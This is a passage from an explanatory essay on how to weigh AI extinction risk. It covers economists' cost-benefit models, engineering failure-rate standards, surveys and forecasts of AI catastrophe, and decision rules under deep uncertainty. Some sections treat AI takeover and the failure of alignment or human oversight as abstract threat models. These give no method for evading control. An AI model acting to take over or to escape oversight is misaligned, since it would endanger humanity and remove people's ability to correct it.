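A simpler calculation leads to the same conclusion. Spending a year's GDP, about $85,000 per person, would lower the risk by a quarter of a percentage point. At $10 million a life, that reduction is worth $25,000 per person. If all ten years of costs count, Jones's baseline case justifies no spending, and on his other assumptions spending is worthwhile only if the baseline risk exceeds roughly 2 to 3 percent.

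This weakens the case for the headline figure, which Gilson reports as at least 1 percent of GDP, but not necessarily the case for AI safety research. Jones's assumption about effectiveness implies that the first $10 billion would remove only about 1 part in 4,500 of the avoidable risk. Someone who expects the first few billion dollars to remove far more, because the easiest work comes first, can accept the rest of his model and still favour a large programme.

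### Trading growth against extinction

Jakub Growiec and Klaus Prettner (2026), in *The Economics of p(doom)*, ask how much risk of extinction people should accept for the wealth that AI might bring. They imagine a planner who wants what is best for humanity and has two options. Humans can stay in charge, with consumption growing at 1.75 percent a year and no danger from AI. Or AI can take over and raise growth to as much as 30 or 40 percent a year, with a probability $p$ that everyone dies at once. If $W_0$ is total wellbeing under human control and $W_A$ is total wellbeing when the takeover goes well, the planner is indifferent when

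$$(1-p)W_A = W_0, \qquad \text{so} \qquad p = 1 - \frac{W_0}{W_A}.$$

The highest acceptable risk depends above all on *relative risk aversion*, which measures how quickly extra consumption loses its value. With a discount rate of 3 percent, Growiec and Prettner's results are:

| Relative risk aversion | Highest acceptable risk if AI raises growth to 5% | If AI raises growth to 30% |
|---|---|---|
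| 0.7 | 40% | Any risk short of certainty |
| 1 | 8.7% | 45% |
| 1.5 | 0.11% | 0.28% |
| 2 | 0.0005% | 0.001% |

They prefer a risk aversion of 1.5, which fits most estimates from people's behaviour, and so conclude that AI should not take over unless the risk is below 0.28 percent. When risk aversion is above 1, wellbeing has an upper limit however much wealth grows, so the benefits of growth are limited, while extinction would still eliminate all wellbeing.

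However, the acceptable risk of 0.28 percent also depends on how close people already are to the ceiling on wellbeing. Growiec and Prettner's tables imply that today's consumption is about 47,000 times the level at which life would be no better than death. In their preferred case, people therefore already have more than 99.5 percent of the greatest wellbeing that any income could bring, and a year of life is worth about 430 years' consumption. Danial Lashkari's *Discussion of “How Much Should We Spend to Reduce AI’s Existential Risk?”* values a year of life at about $250,000, or six years' consumption, which is close to what official American figures imply. Using that value in Growiec and Prettner's formula raises the acceptable risk from 0.28 percent to about 16 percent. Their strictest results therefore come largely from valuing life far more highly than governments do.

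They also calculate what people would pay to make AI safe if nobody can stop its development. With a risk aversion of 1, people would give up 87.5 percent of their consumption every year, forever, to remove a 10 percent risk of immediate extinction. Most of that consumption would come from an economy growing at 30 percent a year, so people would soon be rich even after paying. The figure is an upper limit on sensible spending because it assumes the money buys complete safety.

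Growiec and Prettner say that even Yann LeCun's low estimate would justify paying at least 10 percent of consumption for prevention. But their calculation uses a risk of about 2 percent, which applies only once AI has taken over. Their table gives LeCun's overall estimate as 0.01 percent, because they represent him as thinking that a takeover will almost certainly not happen, so someone with his views would pay much less.

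### Failure rates that engineers accept

Huw Price (2023), in *Big Bang, Low Bar*, starts from safety practice instead of prices. Price is a philosopher who helped to run two Cambridge centres that study existential risk and the future of AI. His principle is that the more disastrous a failure would be, the less probable it must be before anyone may ignore it. The break-even rule implies the same, because the break-even risk reduction $C/L$ shrinks as the loss grows. The principle also helps to explain why hospital emergency rooms accept many false alarms about heart attacks, since a needless examination does far less harm than a missed heart attack.

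Price's main example is the space shuttle Challenger, which broke apart after launch in 1986, killing its crew of seven. Engineers had warned that cold weather could make its rubber seals fail. NASA's managers said they aimed for a 1 in 100,000 risk of catastrophic failure, but the physicist Richard Feynman found that the agency's engineers put the actual risk at about 1 in 100. For AI, Price suggests commercial aviation as a better standard. Assuming about 100,000 flights a day and three serious accidents a year, he estimates roughly one accident per 10 million flights. He calls this a "very crude upper bound" on the acceptable risk from AI that threatens the species.

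American and European regulators use a stricter number for aircraft design. Under their guidance, manufacturers should show that any failure that would destroy an airliner has a probability of at most about one in a billion per flight hour. For nuclear power, the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission uses benchmarks of about 1 in 10,000 per reactor per year for severe core damage and 1 in 100,000 for a large early release of radioactive material.

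Comparing these rates with AI risk requires a common unit. The core-damage benchmark is about 0.1 percent per reactor over a decade, while the aviation figures apply to a single flight or a single hour. If every new AI model posed a risk of 1 in 10 million, a thousand models would together pose a risk of about 1 in 10,000. Price does not say whether a flight corresponds to one model, one year or the whole development of AI, so his bound is thousands of times looser on one reading than on another.

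Scaling the rates by the number of deaths makes them impossible to meet. If a risk of 1 in 100,000 is acceptable when seven lives are at stake, keeping the expected number of deaths the same for 8 billion people allows a risk of only about 1 in 100 trillion. Nobody could show that any new technology is that safe. Aircraft makers can test parts and count flights, and passengers accept the remaining risk because flying is useful. A limit for AI would also have to account for AI's benefits and the cost of making it safer.

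Price's principle is more persuasive as a rule about what to investigate. Examining a warning usually requires much less sacrifice than abandoning a technology, so it is justified at a much lower probability. Price similarly concludes that setting the danger aside requires far stronger evidence than looking into it. He recognises that a mere claim of an enormous disaster could then seem enough to rule out almost anything, but he thinks the probabilities experts give for an AI catastrophe are too high for that worry to apply.

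### What the money would achieve

All of these calculations require an estimate of how much a given action would reduce the risk, and nobody has measured that for AI. Lashkari, an economist at the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, made this point in his comments on Jones's paper. Lashkari argued that Covid-19 clearly killed people and the costs of fighting it were well defined. The danger from AI is more speculative, and it is less clear what an investment in reducing it would consist of. He also warned that framing effects and other biases may have affected the surveys behind the risk estimates.

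One approach is to work out the smallest reduction in risk that would justify the spending. Growiec and Prettner cite an estimate that the world spent about $50 million on reducing catastrophic risks from AI in 2020. Valuing each life at $11.8 million and counting only American deaths, that spending was justified if it lowered the risk of extinction by 1 in 78 million. If the risk was 1 in 10,000 to begin with, the spending had to remove only about 1/7,800 of it. The 2020 figure is long out of date, but it shows that a small budget can be worthwhile even if it reduces the risk very slightly.

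A programme can also be worth its cost when its effect is uncertain. Suppose a $10 billion programme has a 10 percent chance of lowering the risk by 1 in 10,000 and otherwise does nothing. Its expected reduction is 1 in 100,000, which is worth about $39 billion. But this calculation assumes that the programme can't do harm. Safety research might, for example, make AI systems easier to sell and so speed up the development of more dangerous ones. If the programme were equally likely to raise the risk by the same amount, its expected benefit would be zero. The possibility that safety work backfires is therefore a stronger objection than uncertainty about whether it works.

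Lashkari also asked whether the extinction of humanity is the same as the death of every individual. The value of a statistical life covers only the deaths. It leaves out the loss of everything humanity might have gone on to do, as well as catastrophes that people survive, such as a permanent loss of power over their own future. Including either would lower the break-even risk reduction.

### The cost of delay

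Prevention can require delay as well as money, and if advanced AI could cure diseases and extend lives, people will die while they wait for it. Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, compares building AI that far surpasses humans to "risky surgery for a condition that will otherwise prove fatal", the condition being ordinary mortality. Bostrom counts only people who already exist and concludes that even a high probability of catastrophe is often worth accepting. In many cases, Bostrom favours reaching the necessary capability quickly and then pausing briefly before full deployment, according to the abstract quoted in Marginal Revolution's *Optimal timing for superintelligence* (2026).

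A simple example shows why the acceptable risk can be so high. Suppose a woman expects to live another 40 years without superhuman AI and 400 years with it, if the AI goes well. Building it now raises her life expectancy as long as the risk of catastrophe is below 90 percent, because a 10 percent chance of 400 years averages out to 40 years.

But the alternative to building it now is usually to build it later. A little under 1 percent of the world's people die each year, so a year's delay raises the average person's chance of missing the benefits by slightly less than one percentage point. The delay is worth it if it lowers the risk of catastrophe by about the same amount. A healthy 20-year-old would need a much smaller reduction and a 90-year-old a much larger one, but a delay that does nothing for safety is a loss at any age.

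Jones reached a similar conclusion in an earlier model, where relatively large risks could be worth taking if AI lowered mortality. *‘The AI Dilemma’* extends that model to allow for economic growth without advanced AI and for a pause to work on safety. The possibility of growth without AI weakens the case for accepting high risks, because people give up less by waiting. Growiec and Prettner add that AI might increase other dangers, for example by designing pathogens, so longer lives are not guaranteed.

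Some objections to Bostrom concern what he leaves out. One critic in the discussion of *Optimal timing for superintelligence* complained that the calculation assumes away almost all the moral and practical problems, and that people would still quote it in favour of haste. The reply was that a view which counts only existing people is only one part of a sensible ethics. Bostrom notes in the paper that he set aside which timing would minimise existential risk. In *Full speed ahead*, Haggstrom, who at 58 fears that AI will kill him before he reaches 65, finds the case for speed abhorrent in present circumstances.

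Counting only people alive today therefore allows Shulman and Thornley to defend spending on safety without appealing to future generations, but it also gives Bostrom his argument against long delays. The arguments are compatible, because money can fund safety research that doesn't slow AI down. But safety spending and delay can't always be separated, since, as Lashkari points out, most proposals for reducing the risk would also affect how AI develops.

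### Whether the future is worth as much as people claim

Someone who does count future generations can put an enormous value on preventing extinction. The philosopher David Thorstad argues that such values are often exaggerated, and one of his arguments applies especially to people who think the danger is great. Suppose that each century humanity survives is worth $v$, and that the risk of extinction is $r$ in every century. The expected value of the future is then

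$$v(1-r) + v(1-r)^2 + \dots = \frac{v(1-r)}{r}.$$

If the risk of catastrophe is 20 percent in every century, the expected value of the future is only four times the value of one century. Let $r$ be the risk per century and $v$ the value of a century. Removing a fraction $f$ of this century's risk raises the chance of surviving the century by $fr$. Survival is worth $v/r$, counting this century and all later ones, so the gain is $fr \times v/r = fv$. Halving the risk for this century alone is therefore worth half a century, and removing it is worth one century, whatever the level of risk.

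The usual reply is that the risk won't stay the same. If it is 20 percent this century and 0.1 percent in every later one, humanity can expect another 1,000 centuries on average if it survives this one, and halving the present risk adds 100 centuries to its expected future. Anyone who gives this reply must explain why the risk would fall so far, given that new technologies created much of it. The calculation for living Americans is unaffected, because their reasons to avoid being killed this century don't depend on how dangerous the next one will be.

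## How probable is an AI catastrophe, and what if nobody knows?

The break-even rule needs a baseline risk, and published estimates for AI run from below 0.01 percent to above 99 percent. Much of that spread is real disagreement, but the estimates also cover different outcomes. Some cover only human extinction. Others include *disempowerment*, in which people survive but permanently lose power over their own future. Still others cover disasters that kill a tenth of humanity, or only a million people.

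### Surveys of AI researchers

AI Impacts, a research group in Berkeley, ran the best-known survey of AI researchers in 2016, 2022, 2023 and 2024. Researchers answered the latest survey in December 2024, and AI Impacts published the results in September 2026. Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), an article in the Hungarian business press, reports that AI Impacts emailed 19,874 addresses belonging to people who had published at six leading venues in 2023. About 10 percent replied, and 1,580 people remained after AI Impacts removed those it had invited by mistake.

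The main question was how likely future AI advances are to cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". The median answer was 10 percent and the average was 18.3 percent. Including two other versions of the question, researchers gave 1,489 answers, which averaged 18.2 percent. Of these researchers, 51 percent gave a probability of at least 10 percent, and 26 percent gave at least 25 percent.

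The median had been 5 percent in 2023. *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (Kauk, 2026) gives the 2023 average as 16.2 percent, so the average rose by about two points while the median doubled. Because people tend to answer in round numbers such as 5 and 10, a small shift in opinion can move the median from one to the other. The spread of answers matters more than either figure, and in 2023 the middle 90 percent of them ran from 0 to 70 percent.

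None of these figures is a probability of extinction alone. Someone who answers 10 percent may mean a 9 percent chance of disempowerment and a 1 percent chance of extinction. This distinction is easy to overlook. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025), for example, cites a 2023 survey of AI researchers for an average "extinction risk" of 14.4 percent, although the AI Impacts question that year also counted disempowerment.

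AI Impacts also asks researchers to divide 100 percent probability among five possible long-run effects of machines that outperform people at every task. The effects range from "extremely good" to "extremely bad", and human extinction is given as an example of an extremely bad one. This category is broader than extinction, since a respondent might also put a lasting worldwide dictatorship in it. In the 2023 survey, led by Grace, Sandkühler and Stewart, between 38 and 51 percent of respondents, depending on the wording, gave at least a 10 percent chance to outcomes as bad as extinction. Among researchers who expected bad effects to outweigh good ones, 59 percent still gave extremely good outcomes at least a 5 percent chance.

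Nine out of ten people whom AI Impacts invited in 2024 did not reply, and worried researchers may have been keener to answer. As a crude check, if everyone who did not reply would have said zero, the average would fall from 18 percent to about 2 percent, which is still far above LeCun's figure. The sample may also be biased in the other direction, because frontier companies now publish less at the venues AI Impacts drew it from.

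The wording of a question can change the answers greatly. Researchers gave a 50 percent chance that machines would do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2042. When AI Impacts asked instead about the automation of every occupation, the 50 percent date was 2098. An occupation is roughly a bundle of tasks, so the 56-year gap is hard to explain by the definitions alone. AI Impacts' *FAQ* says that misunderstandings have led people to underestimate how robust the survey is. But even a well-run survey can only establish what researchers say, and being skilled at building AI systems doesn't prove that they are good at forecasting the end of humanity.

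Someone who gives a catastrophe a high probability, such as 10 percent, may still worry more about something else. Portfolio mentions another study, of more than 4,000 AI researchers, in which only 3 percent named existential risk as their main concern when they could answer in their own words.

### Forecasts of mass death

The Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how well people predict events, puts questions about AI to a standing panel. The panel includes AI experts, members of the public and *superforecasters*, people with unusually good records in forecasting contests. Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* gives results from May and June 2026. One question concerned a catastrophe, directly caused by AI, that kills more than a tenth of the world's population within five years. The median expert answered as follows:

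| Catastrophe by | If AI progress is slow | If AI progress is rapid |
|---|---|---|
| 2030 | 0.08% | 1% |
| 2050 | 1% | 5% |
| 2100 | 2% | 10% |

Under slow progress, AI remains a capable assistant in 2030. Under rapid progress, it matches or surpasses the best humans at both mental and physical tasks by then. A reader who wants one number has to estimate the probability of each scenario herself. If she gives rapid progress a 1 in 4 chance and ignores everything between the two scenarios, the risk by 2100 is 0.25 × 10 percent (rapid) + 0.75 × 2 percent (slow) = 4 percent.

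With today's population, such a catastrophe would kill more than 800 million people, but it could leave billions alive and civilisation able to recover. Sudden extinction would count as one, so it must be less probable. A bloodless takeover by AI would not count. The Institute's figures therefore can't confirm or refute those of AI Impacts, even where the percentages match.

The Institute's older figures do separate extinction from mass death. In its 2022 tournament, the median superforecaster gave AI a 0.38 percent chance of causing human extinction by 2100, and the median AI specialist gave it 3 percent. For a catastrophe that kills a tenth of humanity, the medians were about 2 and 12 percent. The participants exchanged arguments for months, but their estimates hardly converged. These forecasts predate ChatGPT and are now mostly of historical interest, but they show that people can disagree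 by a factor of eight after reading the same arguments.

Superforecasters sometimes give higher probabilities of AI harm than experts do. In 2026 the Institute asked for the chance that AI would cause an event with at least 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage by 2050. The median superforecaster said 70 percent, the median expert 62 percent, and the public 35 percent. The groups may disagree less about whether AI will do harm than about whether the harm would keep growing. Some forecasters wrote that they expected smaller disasters to lead to protective rules before one could kill a tenth of humanity.

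"Catastrophic" can also mean something much smaller than extinction. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports a study of 272 experts, who rated 24 kinds of AI risk over three rounds in late 2025. They gave 18 of the 24 more than a 10 percent chance of causing a catastrophic outcome by 2030 if the world carries on as usual. An outcome could qualify as catastrophic by causing more than a million deaths or more than $100 billion in losses. These estimates are alarming, but we can learn almost nothing from them about the chance of extinction.

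### Researchers at the extremes

The estimates that reach the newspapers usually come from individuals, and they often leave out the outcome or the date. Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* notes that "doom" means literal extinction to some people, while others include the collapse of civilisation or the loss of human control. These are some of the figures in circulation:

| Person | Outcome | Period or condition | Estimate |
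|---|---|---|---|
| Roman Yampolskiy, AI safety researcher | "Doom" | None given | 99.99% |
| Marcus Williams, OpenAI | Extinction | Three years, without regulation or a coordinated slowdown | 70% |
| Geoffrey Irving, formerly of OpenAI and Google DeepMind | Extinction | None given | About 50% |
| Dario Amodei, head of Anthropic | A catastrophic outcome | None given | 10–25% |
| Evan Hubinger, Anthropic | Extinction | Ten years | Over 10% |
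| Geoffrey Hinton, Nobel laureate | Extinction | Ten years | About 10% |
| Yann LeCun, founder of AMI Labs | "Doom" | None given | Below 0.01% |

*Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (2026) gives the figures for Williams, Irving and Hubinger, though it reports Williams's secondhand. His 70 percent is less of an outlier than it looks, because he assumes that nobody regulates AI or slows it down. Someone who expects governments to step in could accept his figure and still think extinction unlikely.

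Paul Christiano, a prominent researcher on keeping AI under human control, gives different probabilities to different bad outcomes. Lists of estimates often give his as 46 percent, which in the original 2023 post was his probability that humanity would irreversibly spoil its future within ten years of building powerful AI. He put the probability that most humans would die in the same period at only 20 percent. In September 2026, Christiano saw a "meaningful risk" of an irreversible loss of control "in the very near term", according to Chivers (2026), whose headline, *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning*, refers to extinction instead.

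People who volunteer such numbers are an unrepresentative sample. Irving also gave his estimate in a series of filmed interviews by Palisade Research, a non-profit organisation that warns about AI. So did Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind, who put the probability at at least 10 percent and called that absurdly high. According to SMARTmania's *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří*, Palisade admits that it found its subjects through personal contacts and that safety researchers are over-represented.

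They have also read one another's estimates, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it would be if each had worked alone. In an extreme case, Kauk put the AI Impacts question to 241 language models and got a median of 10 percent, with nine in ten models between 3.5 and 15.8 percent. Of the models' explanations, 18 percent mentioned surveys, experts or forecasters. Kauk concludes that the answers are unlikely to be independent judgements. If the models are repeating a published survey, their answers add no evidence beyond it.

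Hinton admits that his own figure is weak. He told CNN that anyone who gives such probabilities is "really just making a wild guess". In September 2026 he told the BBC that a 10 percent chance of extinction within a decade was not an unreasonable estimate, but added that "nobody knows how to estimate it", according to International Business Times' *Five Leading AI Experts Warn Superintelligence Could Kill Humans*.

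### Narayanan and Kapoor's objection

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, think governments should take Hinton's admission literally. In *AI Existential Risk Probabilities Are Too Unreliable to Inform Policy* (2024), they go through the ways a forecaster might justify a probability and argue that none works for AI.

An insurer can estimate the chance of a house fire from the records of thousands of similar houses. Those houses are its *reference class*, a set of past cases similar enough to the new one to predict it. AI has no obvious reference class. The risk looks tiny if AI belongs with the technologies that people once feared would ruin the world, but large if it belongs with the arrival of a more capable species, since humans have displaced many other animals. Statistics cannot settle which comparison is right.

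A good theory can let us estimate the probability of an event without past cases. Astronomers can calculate whether a particular asteroid will hit the Earth, even if nothing like it has hit before, because they have tested the laws of motion on many other objects. Nobody has a tested theory of how systems more capable than humans will behave. Carlsmith's chain of premises helps to organise judgements about the risk of AI catastrophe, but the probability he gives each premise is still a judgement.

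That leaves the forecaster's track record. Superforecasters have earned some trust on elections, wars and prices, where outcomes are known within a few years. Their accuracy on rare events is much harder to measure. Suppose one forecaster gives each of 100 unrelated disasters a 1 in 100 chance, another gives each a 1 in 1,000 chance, and none happens. The chance of that result is about 37 percent if the first forecaster is right and 90 percent if the second is. The result therefore favours the second by a factor of only 2.5, although their estimates differ by a factor of ten. A forecaster could be badly wrong about every rare disaster and still have an excellent record overall.

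People's estimates of small risks also depend on how the question is asked. After its 2022 tournament, the Forecasting Research Institute asked members of the public how likely AI was to cause human extinction. Those who answered in percentages gave a median of a few percent, while those who answered in odds, with examples of rare events to compare, gave a median below one in a million. Narayanan and Kapoor suspect that experts' estimates run high because people who already fear extinction are more likely to make a career of studying it.

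They argue that a government's restrictions on its citizens are legitimate only if it gives reasons those citizens can examine, and that a hunch expressed as a percentage is not such a reason. They don't conclude that the risk is low. They recommend policies that would be worthwhile across the whole range of estimates, including the lowest.

### Deciding without an estimate

The usual reply is that someone who declines to estimate the risk must still decide what to do. Suppose a finance minister turns down the $10 billion programme of AI safety work from the previous section because nobody knows the probability of extinction. She has acted as if she believed the programme would lower the risk by less than about 1 in 390,000. If she funds it, she has acted as if it would lower the risk by more. Even if she never writes down a number, it is fair to ask whether the belief implied by her decision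 is reasonable.

Narayanan and Kapoor could answer that the minister's decision shows at most whether she puts the probability above or below some threshold, and that her reasons may have had nothing to do with extinction. That is true, but knowing which side of a threshold the risk is on is often enough. If a programme is worth its cost at every baseline risk from 0.1 to 20 percent, it doesn't matter that experts can't tell 1 percent from 10. But an international halt to AI development might be a terrible idea if the risk is 0.1 percent and an obvious one if it is 20. Their objection therefore has much more force against drastic measures than against cheap ones.

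The argument also counts against people who want no measures at all. A company that builds a more powerful system acts as though the risk is acceptable, but it has no better reference class, theory or track record for judging this than its critics have. Narayanan and Kapoor would say that a free society places the burden of proof on whoever wants to restrict others. That seems right for most inventions, but less clearly so for an activity that might kill bystanders. For example, we don't normally require neighbours to prove that explosives will go off before we ban storing them in a block of flats.

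Governments already act on probabilities of this poor quality. Deterring a nuclear attack by threatening retaliation depends on judgements about how leaders would behave in a full nuclear war, which has never happened. Most people still expect officials to consider the chance of war, but to treat any precise figure with suspicion.

### When a low estimate depends on an argument

Toby Ord, Rafaela Hillerbrand and Anders Sandberg, then at Oxford, gave a general reason for suspicion of very low estimates in *Probing the Improbable* (2010). Someone who calculates that a disaster has a 1 in a billion chance has calculated it on the assumption that her argument is sound. The theory might be false, the model might leave something out, or she might have made a slip in the arithmetic. If $X$ is the disaster and $A$ is the claim that the argument is sound, then

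$$P(X) = P(X \mid A)\,P(A) + P(X \mid \neg A)\,P(\neg A).$$

The published figure is only $P(X \mid A)$. The main example is the safety of particle colliders, machines that smash particles together at very high speeds. Some people feared that a collider might create a tiny black hole or a *strangelet*, a hypothetical lump of matter that could convert everything it touched into more of itself.

Physicists replied that cosmic rays, some with more energy than any collider can produce, have been striking the Earth for billions of years, and the Earth has survived. That reply is incomplete, because anything a cosmic ray creates is moving fast and might fly straight through the planet, whereas a collider's products could be slow enough to stay. Physicists then pointed to neutron stars and white dwarfs, which are dense enough to stop even the fast products and have also survived.

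Suppose that the safety argument puts the risk at 1 in a billion, and that arguments of this quality have a 1 in 1,000 chance of being flawed. The overall risk then depends mostly on how likely a disaster would be if the argument failed:

| Risk if the argument is flawed | Overall risk |
|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | About 1 in a million |
| 1 in a million | About 2 in a billion |
| 1 in a billion | 1 in a billion |

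In the first row, the true risk is a thousand times the stated one. Making the calculation more precise wouldn't help, because nearly all of the risk comes from the possibility that the calculation is irrelevant. By itself, a stated risk of 1 in a billion is therefore weak evidence that the true risk is that low.

A flawed safety argument doesn't make disaster likely, though. We have to estimate the figure in the left-hand column from whatever else we know. For colliders, that evidence is fairly reassuring, since physicists have run a great many new experiments without causing a disaster. Having more than one independent argument also helps. If two such arguments each have a 1 in 1,000 chance of being flawed, the chance that both are is 1 in a million. However, the cosmic-ray and neutron-star arguments share a good deal of physics, so one mistake might invalidate both.

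The designers of an American hydrogen bomb made such a mistake in 1954. They expected the test, named Castle Bravo, to yield about 6 megatons because they assumed that one of the two kinds of lithium in the bomb would play no part in the explosion. That lithium did contribute, and the yield was 15 megatons.

Adrian Kent, a physicist at Cambridge, had raised a more basic complaint about the collider reports in 2000. In *Fundamental Physics, Existential Risks and Human Futures*, Kent (2026) recalls colleagues who resisted the idea that a risk must be judged by its impact as well as its probability. They had offered an upper bound of 2 in 100,000 on the chance of destroying the Earth. With about 6 billion people alive, that bound allows for more than 100,000 expected deaths, which Kent calls "decidedly unreassuring". The real risk may have been far lower, but nobody would approve an ordinary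 experiment on the basis of such a high limit on expected deaths.

The colliders have since run for years without a catastrophe. This is very little evidence about which estimate was right, because we would almost certainly have survived whether the risk was 1 in 1,000 or 1 in a billion.

The same reasoning raises very low estimates of AI risk. LeCun's figure of less than 0.01 percent depends on his expectation that engineers will make AI safe as they develop it. Suppose that expectation has a 5 percent chance of being wrong, and that the risk would be 5 percent if it were. The total risk is then about 0.26 percent, roughly 26 times his figure. AI has no equivalent of the neutron star evidence, so 5 percent looks like a low estimate of the chance that he is wrong.

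Allowing for a flawed argument also lowers very high estimates. If Yampolskiy's argument for 99.99 percent has a 1 in 10 chance of being flawed, and the risk would be 5 percent in that case, the overall risk is about 90 percent. That is still dreadful, but humanity's chance of survival has risen from 1 in 10,000 to almost 1 in 10. Anyone who claims near-certainty in either direction needs an argument good enough to support it.

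### Four ways to survive

Arguments about AI risk usually start with a story of how people die, and sceptics then point out how speculative the story is. Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne, in *AI Survival Stories*, turn this around and ask how humanity would survive. They identify four main possibilities:

- **Technical plateau.** Scientific obstacles prevent AI from ever becoming powerful enough to destroy us.
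- **Cultural plateau.** Humanity bans the research that would make it powerful enough.
- **Alignment.** Extremely powerful systems exist, but their goals keep them from destroying us.
- **Oversight.** Some systems have dangerous goals, but people reliably detect and disable them.

Each story has its own difficulties. Anyone who expects a technical plateau has to explain why progress would stop despite the money and talent going into AI, and why large numbers of systems only as clever as people could not cause a catastrophe. A ban would require rival countries and companies to give up something each of them wants. Alignment is difficult because AI systems and people may come into conflict over resources and over human attempts to control the systems. Oversight would have to work almost perfectly for a very long time, because small risks accumulate and developers tend to use any gain in safety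 to build something more powerful.

Humanity is destroyed only if all four stories fail, so Cappelen and colleagues, like Carlsmith, multiply conditional probabilities, in this case those of each story failing. If each story has a 50 percent chance, the probability of destruction is 0.5⁴, or 6.25 percent. If each has a 10 percent chance, the probability is 66 percent, and if each has a 90 percent chance, it is 0.01 percent. Cappelen and colleagues consider the 90 percent estimate unreasonably optimistic given the difficulties, and conclude that the risk is significant, "say at least 5%".

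They defend the figure with a simpler calculation. Suppose that the two plateaus together have an 80 percent chance of saving us. The total risk is then below 5 percent only if alignment or oversight has more than a 75 percent chance of working when both plateaus fail. So an optimist has to be quite confident in some particular way of avoiding catastrophe.

This helps us understand LeCun's estimate, because 90 percent confidence in each story produces exactly 1 in 10,000. Several fairly good safeguards can justify a very low probability more easily than one supposedly perfect safeguard. But the later safeguards would still have to work 90 percent of the time after the earlier ones had failed, when AI is likely to be hard to control.

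The 5 percent is also somewhat suspect, because listing more ways to survive lowers the product, just as listing more steps towards disaster does. A fifth story with a 50 percent chance would cut the moderate estimate from 6.25 to about 3 percent. Cappelen and colleagues mention several candidates, such as hostile AI systems that keep one another in check, but treat them as special cases of their four stories.

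Their time frame matters even more. They ask whether humanity will survive for a few thousand years, and some of their arguments depend on that length of time. For example, the worry that small risks accumulate is much weaker over a few decades. A 5 percent risk spread evenly over 3,000 years is about 1 in 600 per century. They say that their challenges also apply to shorter periods, but a politician who quotes the 5 percent as the risk in her lifetime has misread it. They also define "survival" unusually. They count near-extinction and the loss of human autonomy as failures to survive, but not a world in which AI systems govern and leave people free in their private lives.

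Kate Vredenburgh, a philosopher at the London School of Economics, objects in a published response that the definition omits wellbeing. People might survive with their autonomy intact and still have lives so poor that the outcome is as bad as extinction. She also doubts that one of the four stories coming true would be enough. Drawing on Kasirzadeh's account of risks that build up gradually, she compares AI to the banking system before a financial crisis. Banks become connected and fragile over many years, and then a shock brings them down together, even if no single bank is powerful enough to wreck the economy.

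If AI risk works like that, a technical plateau might not prevent a catastrophe. Systems no more capable than today's could still make power grids, markets and armies fragile if everyone came to depend on them. The first factor in the multiplication would then reduce the total risk less than it seems to. Vredenburgh suggests something like the stress tests that central banks use to work out how a bank would cope with a sudden shock. She admits that nobody has yet developed good ways to measure how vulnerable a society is to AI.

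Cappelen and colleagues think an AI accident is one of the more likely routes to a ban, so they recommend preparing to use accidents to bring one about. Vredenburgh replies that gradual fragility may not produce a useful accident until it is too late. She adds that a regulator who left safety rules weak in the hope of a helpful disaster would be using the victims as mere means.

### Maximin

Some decision theorists recommend rules that don't require a probability for cases of *deep uncertainty*, when the evidence doesn't support any single probability well. The invented example below can be used to compare these rules. Scores run from 0 for extinction to 100 for advanced AI that goes well and arrives soon.

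| Choice | AI is safe | AI is dangerous | AI is safe, and only AI can stop a pandemic that would kill everyone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Build at full speed | 100 | 0 | 100 |
| Build slowly, with safety work | 90 | 45 | 45 |
| Ban advanced AI | 50 | 50 | 0 |

If AI is dangerous, building it at full speed kills everyone. Safety work prevents this half the time, so building slowly scores 45, the average of 90 and 0. In the last column, building slowly gets AI ready for the pandemic only half the time, so it scores 45 there too. A ban scores 50 without a pandemic because people survive but miss the benefits of AI.

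*Maximin* is the rule of choosing the option whose worst outcome is least bad. Leaving the pandemic aside, the worst outcome of building at either speed is extinction, because safety work can fail. The worst outcome of a ban is 50, so maximin selects the ban, even if the chance that AI is dangerous is one in a trillion. The economist John Harsanyi made the same objection with everyday cases, arguing that someone who lived by maximin could never cross a road.

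The philosopher John Rawls, who made the rule famous, recommended it only when the chooser has little basis for any probabilities, cares little about gains above the safe minimum, and could face intolerable outcomes by taking the risk. AI arguably meets the first and last conditions. Whether it meets the second depends on how much people would lose by going without advanced AI, and someone with an incurable illness may think they would lose a great deal.

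If we include the pandemic again, a ban can also end in extinction. All three options then have the same worst outcome, so maximin gives no reason to prefer any of them. The pandemic is worth including because, as Cappelen and colleagues note, advanced AI may lower the chance that something else destroys humanity, even as it adds a danger of its own. A defender of the ban can reply that a pandemic which only AI could stop is too improbable to count. That may well be true, but it is a judgement about probability, and maximin was appealing because it could be applied without such judgements.

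### The precautionary principle

The *precautionary principle* uses probabilities loosely. In Vredenburgh's rough version, decision-makers should not choose policies with "a suitable likelihood of a very serious harm". If the threshold for ruling out an option is a 1 percent chance of extinction, and there is a 5 percent chance that AI is dangerous, the principle forbids building AI at full speed. This is presumably what the principle's supporters want.

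But suppose there is also a 2 percent chance of the pandemic. The risk of extinction is then 5 percent for building at full speed, 3.5 percent for building slowly and 2 percent for a ban. The principle forbids all three, but humanity has to choose one. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein has long objected that regulations create risks too and that applying the precautionary principle consistently leads to paralysis.

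Defenders of the principle could amend it to favour the option with the lowest risk of extinction, which in the example would be the ban. The amended principle gives an answer, but it needs estimates for both the danger and the pandemic, the kind that Narayanan and Kapoor distrust. It also ignores everything except extinction, so it would sacrifice every benefit of AI to lower the risk from 2.0001 to 2 percent.

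Vredenburgh raises a different problem, which she takes from the philosopher Johanna Thoma. The principle gives different answers depending on how many decisions one considers together. Suppose developers will release 500 powerful systems, each with a 1 in 10,000 chance of causing extinction. The principle allows each release, because its risk is far below a 1 percent threshold, but forbids the whole series, because the combined risk is about 5 percent.

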